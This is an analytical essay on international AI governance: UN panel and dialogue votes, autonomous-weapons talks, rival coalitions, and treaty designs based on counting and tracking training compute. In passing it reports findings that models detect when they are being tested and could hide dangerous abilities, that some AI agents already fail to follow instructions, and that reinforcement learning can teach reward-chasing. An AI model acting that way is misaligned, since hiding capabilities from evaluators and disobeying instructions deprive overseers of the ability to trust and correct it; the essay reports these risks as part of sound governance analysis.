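The United States did not demand a vote on the resolution in August 2025. At the same meeting it forced one on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against, according to the UN record. Six months later it did demand a vote on AI, over Guterres's list of 40 experts. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to AP, US allies in Europe and Asia voted for the appointments, as did Russia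 and China.

Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Her government wanted to speed up AI development and work with "like-minded nations". It would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained that the experts had not been selected transparently.

The charge that the panel overreaches is weak, because the panel may not even recommend policies. The worry that it could overreach later makes more sense, since the review might lead to treaty talks. The complaint about selection has some merit. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, but Guterres then presented a single list that members had to accept or reject whole. Ukraine abstained because the list included a Russian expert whom the Ukrainian delegate linked to a large state-owned bank.

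The panel's supporters wanted different things from it, but they could all back it without agreeing on any rule for AI. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, asked for fair inclusion in shaping the rules. China's own delegate wanted the panel to treat capacity-building, which covers help with computing power, skills and institutions, as a "core issue". Cyprus, for the European Union, stressed scientific excellence and independence, and Britain asked the members to publish their working methods, according to the UN.

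### The vote of November 2026

The coalition split over a Russian draft resolution in support of the panel and the dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and the Assembly's economic committee approved it on 24 November. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release. Russian outlets report 42 abstentions. The full Assembly is due to vote on the draft in December.

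The draft opposes a monopoly over AI by a few countries and companies, and calls for developing countries to have wider access to it (Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026)). Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian diplomat, said that the draft appealed to countries that want to build their digital future without a few states and corporations dictating to them. Brazil, China and India voted for it.

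Among the opponents, the United States said the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the text departed from an earlier commitment and tried to shape the review of digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. Some sympathetic governments also had reservations. Mexico voted yes but asked members to respect the mandates they had already agreed, and Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poor countries to take a meaningful part in the next dialogue.

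The 57 votes against are poor evidence that 57 governments want the UN to have no role in AI, since most of these countries had supported the panel in February. The 79 votes in favour are also poor evidence of a united global South. Even if all 79 had come from the Group of 77, which has 134 developing countries as members, 55 members would not have voted in favour.

The deeper disagreement is between the United States and China. At the Security Council in September, the American representative rejected global governance of AI and "shifting responsibility" to international organisations, according to the Russian technology site CNews. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits and close cooperation, and accused some major powers of trying to keep their lead through monopoly and digital hegemony. Each country's position fits its interests. The United States leads and expects to stay ahead,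 so by Ikenberry's reasoning it has little to gain from binding itself. China is behind, so it would gain from any rule that slowed the leader or spread the technology.

### What the panel found

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027. The preliminary report's main point about governance is that policymakers need evidence to decide well, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The panel calls this an evidence dilemma.

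Some of the difficulty is that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders assess independently. It concludes that without similar assessment of AI, assurance of safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

The tests are also becoming less reliable. A model may have memorised the answers during training, and some tests are now too easy to distinguish between strong models. Models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested, and could then hide a dangerous ability. Methods for testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are still immature.

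Dozens of instruments for governing AI already exist, but a few corporations account for much of this activity, and the instruments rarely include a way to measure whether they work. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the staff to assess the most capable models. The panel suggests setting up national and regional AI safety institutes, lending technical experts to regulators, and forming coalitions to share computing power, data and money.

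The panel includes two Americans, two Chinese experts and a Russian. Its members broadly agreed that no one has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. They also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some already don't. Individual members need not endorse every line, but the mix of nationalities makes it harder for a government to dismiss such findings as the work of a rival's scientists.

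The panel can do little about the main gap it identified. It may only synthesise existing research, so if a company keeps a worrying test result to itself, the panel has no right to ask for it. A yearly report is also slow for this subject. According to the panel, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The panel can publish short briefs between reports, which helps it respond faster.

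### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in a debate on AI. If those 111 were all on the advisory body's list of 118 outsiders, nearly every country on that list attended. This breadth of attendance is the UN's clearest achievement on AI so far, and no other forum has matched it.

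Participants did not agree much on what to do. Before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first (IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026)). A country with no advanced models and little prospect of building one may reasonably worry more about missing the benefits than about someone losing control of a system abroad, though it would suffer from that too.

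The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, reported four areas of "emerging convergence". According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, participants agreed that AI holds great promise if countries weigh its risks, that closing gaps in computing power and skills requires investment, that human rights, and especially children, need protection, and that no single government or company can govern AI alone.

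Agreement on human rights looks limited. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a review of the delegations' statements by three lawyers, found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, but the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, so a group's common statement can hide differences among its members. The review also found little on how to keep AI from endangering peace and security. The lawyers think universal access to AI is the theme most likely to produce real commitments.

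The most practical proposal was to connect the rules that countries already have. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would link existing initiatives without creating a regulator. Costa Rica suggested a minimum to reach by 2027: shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. A developer could then use one set of tests to satisfy several governments, and a regulator could learn from an accident abroad. Chatham House concludes that this would help other countries but could not bind the United States or China.

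Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, thought binding global rules were essentially unachievable in the current climate.

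The ITU's technical standards may matter more in the short run. In March 2025 it adopted what it calls the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general models behind most AI products. A state-backed Chinese institute leads the work of turning it into a shared testing system. Countries and companies can ignore ITU standards, but buyers and regulators often adopt ready-made standards because writing their own is expensive. The people who write a test also decide what counts as safe. Chinese officials and companies have put far more effort into this work than most Western ones.

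### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a further human decision. Governments discuss them in a separate forum under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. The parties agreed in November 2013 to start these talks. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

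In 2019 the parties accepted eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement by the end of 2026 and left open whether it would be a treaty. Guterres urged states that year to conclude a binding treaty by the same date. On 21 November 2026 governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave the experts two more years, again without deciding whether the rules will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

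Consensus is hard to reach even among willing states. If 128 governments each have a 99 per cent chance of accepting a draft, independently of one another, the chance that all accept it is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent. Under a two-thirds rule, the same draft would almost certainly pass. Real governments influence each other, and a small state rarely wants to be the only one objecting. A great power minds this much less, so in practice consensus gives the strongest states something like a veto.

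The General Assembly votes by majority and has been much bolder. In December 2024 it called for further consultations on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. In 2025 it demanded that humans keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. According to the UN, that text passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, but the votes against included the United States, Russia, Britain and France, four of the five permanent members of the Security Council.

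Supporters of a ban could also leave the forum and write their own treaty. Campaigners and friendly governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Those treaties have led to the destruction of many millions of weapons, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either one. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear an attack.

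A treaty of this kind would probably work less well for autonomous weapons. An inspector can recognise a landmine, but a software update could let a drone that had needed a human operator choose its own targets. A country that gave up such weapons would struggle to check that its neighbours had too. That is a reason to keep the main military powers in the talks, but those powers have used the consensus rule to delay a decision while armies develop the weapons.

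### Clubs outside the UN

While UN members hold talks, smaller groups of countries are organising around the two leading powers. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days after the Geneva meeting opened, to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed it a year earlier, and the founders included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. WAICO will be an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, and its stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

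Guterres attended the signing and called the new body a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping had announced in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His support is a little surprising, because an organisation with its own members and headquarters could compete with the UN's dialogue. He may have thought he would have more influence over it by taking part. His support also exposed him to the American complaint that authoritarian governments influence the UN's work on AI.

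The United States leads Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI among friendly countries. Britain has signed it. Pax Silica deals with who can build advanced AI and leaves safety rules largely to each government. At home, President Trump brought executives of leading AI firms together in September 2026 to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times.

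The third grouping, on safety, is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of warnings about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories do include some of the firms that build the most capable models. The UN's dialogue can invite such firms but can't commit them to anything.

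These clubs have the advantage of being small. Hoffman and colleagues' study of treaties found that agreements among fewer countries tend to have larger effects, and small groups can also agree on details that 193 states never would. But a club built around one of the two leading countries is unlikely to restrain that country. The UN includes both of them, while neither WAICO nor Pax Silica does.

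### A framework within a year

On 23 November 2026 Guterres asked governments to agree on a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. He was speaking in Barbados at the end of an AI safety summit he hosted with the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley. He suggested that countries begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He also wanted countries to report serious incidents and near misses to one another (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

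In 2023 Guterres favoured an AI agency, but he now wants national rules that fit together instead of a single model for everyone. The summit's final declaration is a political appeal without firm funding. It supports a fund to help poorer countries use AI, with an initial target of about three billion dollars, but names no donors. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to the framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade them.

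A framework without the United States and China would still have some uses. Other governments could pool accident reports, share the cost of testing, and keep publicizing the panel's evidence. But the most useful reports come from the places where incidents happen, and the most capable models are American or Chinese. The two governments could keep the worst cases secret. The Security Council has the legal power to order all states to report, but either government could veto the order.

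The UN has even less control over companies. The ITU has tried to involve them directly through a commission on AI whose more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese firm ZTE. Companies can express their views there without accepting any duties. Stokel-Walker reports that the commission has no regulatory mandate and no members from civil society or universities.

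Mottley suggested more direct pressure. She wants the right to shut off any AI system that Barbados buys as a condition of the purchase, and compensation from a laboratory if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. A developer would lose almost nothing by refusing those terms to a country of fewer than 300,000 people, but would find it much harder to refuse a hundred countries together. The UN is one of the few places where so many buyers could agree on common terms. However, governments put capacity-building ahead of safety in their submissions to the dialogue, and those that want AI most have the least to gain from threatening to do without it.

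## Four designs for a binding international authority over AI

None of the UN's AI bodies can order a company to stop training a model. Researchers have published designs for authorities that could. One would inspect countries' AI industries much as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. Another would certify national regulators and shut uncertified countries out of markets. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, wants the United States and China to lead a ban on large training runs. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes that a group of democracies build the most advanced AI together and restrict everyone else. All of these designs depend on controlling computer chips.

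### Counting chips and operations

A company trains a large AI model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A compute threshold limits the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is the number of chips multiplied by their working speed and the time they run. Researchers often use Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, as a yardstick. At half that speed, 16 H100s would complete 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years, and 10,000 would complete 10²⁶ in about four months.

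Regulators would rather limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty. A developer does, however, know roughly how many operations it plans to use in training.

New chips are also unusually easy to trace because so few companies are involved in making them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs. Many steps in the supply chain have one to three manufacturers, whereas export-controlled nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

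Chips that companies have already installed are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate any site with 10,000 H100s or more by its size and electricity use. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to locate.

Inspectors then have to find out whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one, because the same hardware can do both. Training needs much faster connections between chips, at least with the methods of 2025, so inspectors could allow only slow cables. They could also measure power use, or rerun a sample of the owner's declared work and compare the results. Belfield describes a lighter method, which the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. An auditor sends a puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that is running a secret training run can't solve it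 in time. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

Chips could eventually report their own activity, but Scher and colleagues expect hardware that can resist government tampering to take two to five years to develop. Until then, they propose stationing inspectors at the sites or having the owners switch the machines off.

### An inspection agency with a chip treaty

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, builds on rules that governments were already writing in 2024. Companies would first tell their own government about any planned training run above a threshold, which was 10²⁶ operations at the time. Later they would have to show that the run was acceptably safe and perhaps get permission. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. It could grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, starting with joint tests of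 models and later inspecting data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also help countries share the benefits of the technology.

A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar any country whose system the agency had not certified from importing advanced chips. Every advanced chip would have an identity number in a registry, and auditors would track chips from owner to owner. The IAEA has to leave heavy penalties to the Security Council, but chip exporters could impose this ban themselves if enough of them joined the agreement.

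Belfield's rules would bind governments directly, and would bind five to ten very large companies through national law. That is few companies to inspect, but critics of the nuclear comparison doubt that inspection would achieve much. A thief has to carry plutonium away, and a bomb uses it up, but anyone who steals a trained model can copy it without limit, so inspectors have to act before training ends. The IAEA also knows roughly how much plutonium makes a bomb, while nobody knows how many computing operations it takes to train a dangerous model. Data centres also do so much legal work that finding one doesn't prove a violation. American consultants raised the same objection to inspecting enrichment plants in 1946.

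In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that the knowledge needed to train capable models is already too widespread for a non-proliferation policy to be enforceable. They also think leaving powerful AI to a few organisations would be a mistake, because one failure or theft could then do much more damage.

Belfield answers that frontier training is physical, scarce and very expensive. If past trends continued, the largest run in 2030 could use tens of millions of H100s' worth of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people, and no group could hide that. Mauricio Baker concluded in "Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties" (2023) that, with enough preparation, checking an AI agreement need be no harder than the problems that nuclear inspectors have managed. That preparation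 would be considerable, because engineers would have to develop ways of checking chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to build a partial inspection system before they needed a complete one.

The reply works for training but is weak once a model has been trained, because a registry of chips gives little information about who is using a published or stolen model. Belfield also admits that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for chips, and there is now evidence that they have.

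Belfield's agency would have less leverage over the strongest countries. Countries that need to import chips have a reason to join, but the United States, whose companies design them, could refuse inspection and lose little, and China is building its own supply chain. The five nuclear-weapon states were in a similar position when they volunteered only some of their civilian plants for inspection. Belfield also suggests that a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies could carry out the largest training runs. That would give the allies control over both the most powerful models and the supply of chips. The allies could then call a rival unsafe when they really wanted to hold it back.

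### Certifying countries, as in aviation

In "International Governance of Civilian AI" (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or models. Its auditors would check whether a country's laws and regulators met agreed standards. National regulators would license and inspect the companies, so no foreign inspector would need to see a laboratory's secrets.

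Other governments would enforce the standards by banning imports of goods made with AI from any uncertified country. They could also stop selling it specialised chips. A country might even have to apply both bans to keep its own certificate. This would discourage governments from leaving enforcement to others, because one that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own export markets.

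Trager and colleagues borrow from ICAO's audits and from the Financial Action Task Force, a body of about 40 members that sets rules against money laundering. The Task Force publishes a list of countries with weak controls. It can't fine them, but banks become wary of dealing with them. In "Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing" (2019), Julia Morse found that listed countries passed laws against terrorist financing faster than similar countries that were not listed.

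Border controls work better for aviation than they would for AI. Officials can turn away an unsafe airline when it lands at a foreign airport, but an AI service can reach customers through the internet, and a customs officer can't tell whether AI helped to design a shoe. The Montreal Protocol could ban refrigerators containing CFCs because somebody could open one and check. As companies use AI for more of their work, a strict ban on goods "whose supply chains embody AI" would come to cover almost all trade, so governments would probably do better to restrict a short list, such as chips, cloud computing and AI services.

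The auditors would be good at finding governments that had neglected their duties, as Thailand's had in aviation, but much worse at catching a government that ran its own secret project. The proposal also covers only civilian AI.

Small and middle-sized countries would have the strongest reason to join, since each depends more on trade with the rest of the world than the rest of the world depends on trade with it. The pressure on outsiders would grow with each new member, as it did with the ozone treaty. The United States and China are so large that cutting either off would hurt everybody else too. Certification could still embarrass them, much as foreign regulators put pressure on their American counterpart by grounding the Boeing 737 MAX.

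The most likely abuse would come from countries with rich markets or essential machines. They could write standards that suited their own companies, or refuse a certificate to a competitor. Trager and colleagues' design reduces this risk a little by separating the organisation that audits from the governments that impose bans. A government would then have to ignore a public audit to punish a country that had passed it.

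### A US–China coalition to stop superintelligence

The MIRI draft would go much further than either of these designs. Its purpose is to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues believe that nobody knows how to make such a system safe, that it would probably cause human extinction, and that a halt might have to last for decades. The draft's limits are therefore below what companies had already done when it was written in 2025.

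| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data first, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ | Banned |

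The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit of 10²⁴. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025, and people could keep using them.

Owners of more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal computing power, would have 120 days to move them to declared sites. A set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own one. Its owner could run small experiments without supervision, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Companies could keep ownership of their chips and continue running existing models. Each country would update its register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

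An Executive Council would govern the coalition. Its first members, the United States and China, could admit others. The Council would appoint the head of a technical body, set policy and approve surprise inspections, all by consensus. Each member could also veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

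The two countries would check each other partly with their own spies and satellites, which the treaty would protect from interference. Penalties for other countries would begin with sanctions and visa bans. If a state persisted in trying to build superintelligence, members could act to disrupt its work. Gathering the chips together would make them easier to disable, which the draft lists as an advantage. But a government that distrusts its rivals may see a register of its data centres as a list of targets, as Soviet officials might have seen a survey of their uranium mines in 1946.

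The veto protects the United States and China from each other but gives everyone else little protection from either. Suppose a French hospital group wanted to train a medium-sized model. Either inspector could refuse, and the technical body would share what it learned about the run with both governments. France would have no vote unless the two had invited it onto the Council. If the United States or China cheated, no higher authority could penalize it, and the other could only retaliate or leave.

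The design could also give governments new power over their own people. Members would have to stop anyone from publishing, funding or even teaching prohibited AI research. To check this, officials would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and listen to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues accept that such powers invite abuse, but argue that the present course is worse because the first people to control a superintelligence, whom they number at between one and ten, could hold more power than anyone in history. Their argument is strong for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is far off would be accepting the surveillance for very little benefit.

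### Better algorithms and weaker limits

The ban on research addresses a weakness in every compute threshold, which is that better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had taken 10²⁶ at the start, and the owner of 16 unsupervised chips could do in a week what had once taken two years. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, is thought to have cut the operations needed to about a seventh.

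The coalition's voting rule would make this worse. The threshold has to fall regularly to stay equally strict, but either Council member could block a reduction, and without reductions the treaty would gradually weaken. An AI treaty could instead lower its threshold automatically every year, borrowing from the Montreal Protocol's automatic cut, and require consensus to cancel a reduction.

Recent figures suggest that compute was already a poor guide to capability. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records (Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026)). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models. The company has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to the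 Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much.

The day after the disclosure, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, called it very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, and thought that unmonitored chips might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" left room for the strongest models to have used more compute, and that the danger depended on how much compute the dangerous abilities needed. Both points are reasonable. The disclosure means that Belfield's starting threshold would have missed most of a leading company's releases, though MIRI's limit, which is a hundred times lower, would probably have caught them. It does not show that a few hundred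 hidden chips could produce a leading model.

Companies are discussing other measures. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits based on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's own figures and a list of the measure's drawbacks. The main one is that pretraining loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

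Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored much lower on the index, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first (IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). It would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase rewards in ways their makers did not intend. Kaplan prefers a combination of tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, evidence of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies.

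These measures give regulators more information than a count of operations, but they are harder to verify between hostile states. Inspectors can meter a data centre from outside, but they need access to a finished model to test it. The UN's scientific panel warned that the model may detect the test. The tests also come after training, when the dangerous model file may already exist.

Another approach is to limit the share of their chips that companies use for certain kinds of work. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they divide their chips and that an independent auditor verify the figures. They would cap the share for research into more capable AI at 15 per cent, and estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year. Finding better algorithms takes experiments that run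 on chips, so the cap would address part of the erosion at its source, slowing the discovery of better algorithms without preventing it.

### Would Washington want the bargain?

MIRI's draft gives most countries a clear reason to join, because members could buy chips and make them under supervision, while sellers would normally refuse to sell to non-members. The United States would give up its lead, as the draft admits, and would still have to trust that China was not cheating. China would give up the chance to overtake the United States, though it would lose less from a freeze because it is behind.

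Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in late November 2026 that a pause in AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He expects that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause research soon to show it is serious, and then negotiate a deal such as MIRI's. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without falling behind.

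Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the United States could slow down alone for about six months before a Chinese company caught up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, but estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American work. Because a slower leader gives them less to copy, a temporary slowdown is safer than the current gap suggests, though it doesn't replace an agreement if the problem takes years to solve.

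In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that a larger lead would persuade the US to slow down. People in Washington told her they would accept a slower pace if the country were further ahead, but nobody could say how far was enough. If she is right, American leaders will agree to a treaty only if they fear the technology itself, because no lead over China will reassure them.

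### Intelsat, 1964 to 2001

MacAskill takes his model from communications satellites rather than nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, the research group where he works, gives two reasons why it chose partners. A shared system would bring telephone and television links to developing countries, which would be a victory over the Soviet Union in the contest for influence. American officials also expected that without one, the telephone company AT&T would build a monopoly that served only rich countries.

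In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries set up Intelsat to own the satellite system. COMSAT, a private company the US government had created for the purpose, managed it and bought satellites from other companies. Members invested money, paid for what they used and shared the returns.

Each member's share of the votes depended on its use of the system, which the members first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5. But on fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5 per cent from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so it needed the support of at least one European government. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without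 agreement, and Europe could no longer block them by itself. In practice members decided most things unanimously.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent in 1969, in time for the moon landing. The Soviet Union started a rival system in 1971, but it stayed small. The United States had won its favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped its vote at 40 per cent and took management away from COMSAT. Competitors appeared over the following decades, and after the Cold War the rich members lost interest in subsidising a common system. They privatised Intelsat in 2001.

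### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out MacAskill's plan, which he presents as unfinished and supports only tentatively. The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can.

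The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The last four matter because the chip industry depends on them. China could join later, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely.

Votes would be based on investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the eight other founders would together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", with half divided equally and half by population. Countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but only countries would vote. The United States could therefore decide ordinary matters alone, which it could not always do at Intelsat.

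Major decisions would need two-thirds of the vote. They include:

- which company builds the AI, and when to use a model or publish its weights;
- the limits on what values and loyalties the AI may have, such as a rule against loyalty to one country or person;
- who may join, which countries are in good standing, and how to enforce the rules;
- changes to the treaty.

With all eight other founders on its side, the United States would have 67 per cent, just enough. MacAskill's summary also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so four of the nine could block a decision. His draft treaty leaves this requirement out, so the United States could reach two-thirds without the other founders if any new investor with 15 per cent sided with it. If shares that carry no vote, or that nobody has bought, are left out of the count, the United States could reach two-thirds by itself, and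 amend the treaty as it liked, once those shares made up 22 per cent of the total. Companies alone could buy 23 per cent.

Some of the checks are physical. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the machines down. If engineers can make this work, each of the nine founders would also hold part of the encrypted model, which could run only if six of them agreed. But the founders would have to decrypt a model to use it, and an American team running one on American soil might then be able to copy it. The switches might deter better if each country could shut down machines on another's territory, but then one unhappy government could stop the whole project.

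Under the summary, members would not train frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty is again less strict, allowing training runs above 10²⁷ operations if the project approves them and can verify that they won't create an AI able to automate AI research. Companies would need no permission for runs below that threshold. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than a tenth of that amount. The project could lower the threshold, but as written, the treaty would let companies train many leading models in competition with a project meant to have a monopoly.

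MacAskill wants that monopoly so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. The project would first pay for training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead. He accepts that this would make AGI arrive sooner and says he would gladly trade time for control. Scher and colleagues would call that a bad trade, because nobody learns how to make a superintelligence safe just by having a monopoly.

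The United States would gain money, foreign talent, a secure supply of chips and formal control. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines, close their markets or build a rival project. These threats seem remote today, but MacAskill expects them to become more believable if governments come to believe that AGI is near and that whoever builds it could dominate the others. The allies would join because the United States might otherwise build AGI without them.

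Non-member countries in good standing would get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Non-members that trained large models without permission would lose all AI-related trade. China would have to choose between living under an authority with an American majority and being shut out. The Soviet Union faced a milder version of that choice and built its own satellites. MacAskill lists the risk of a race or war with China as a disadvantage of his plan compared with a UN project, though he thinks a UN project is less feasible.

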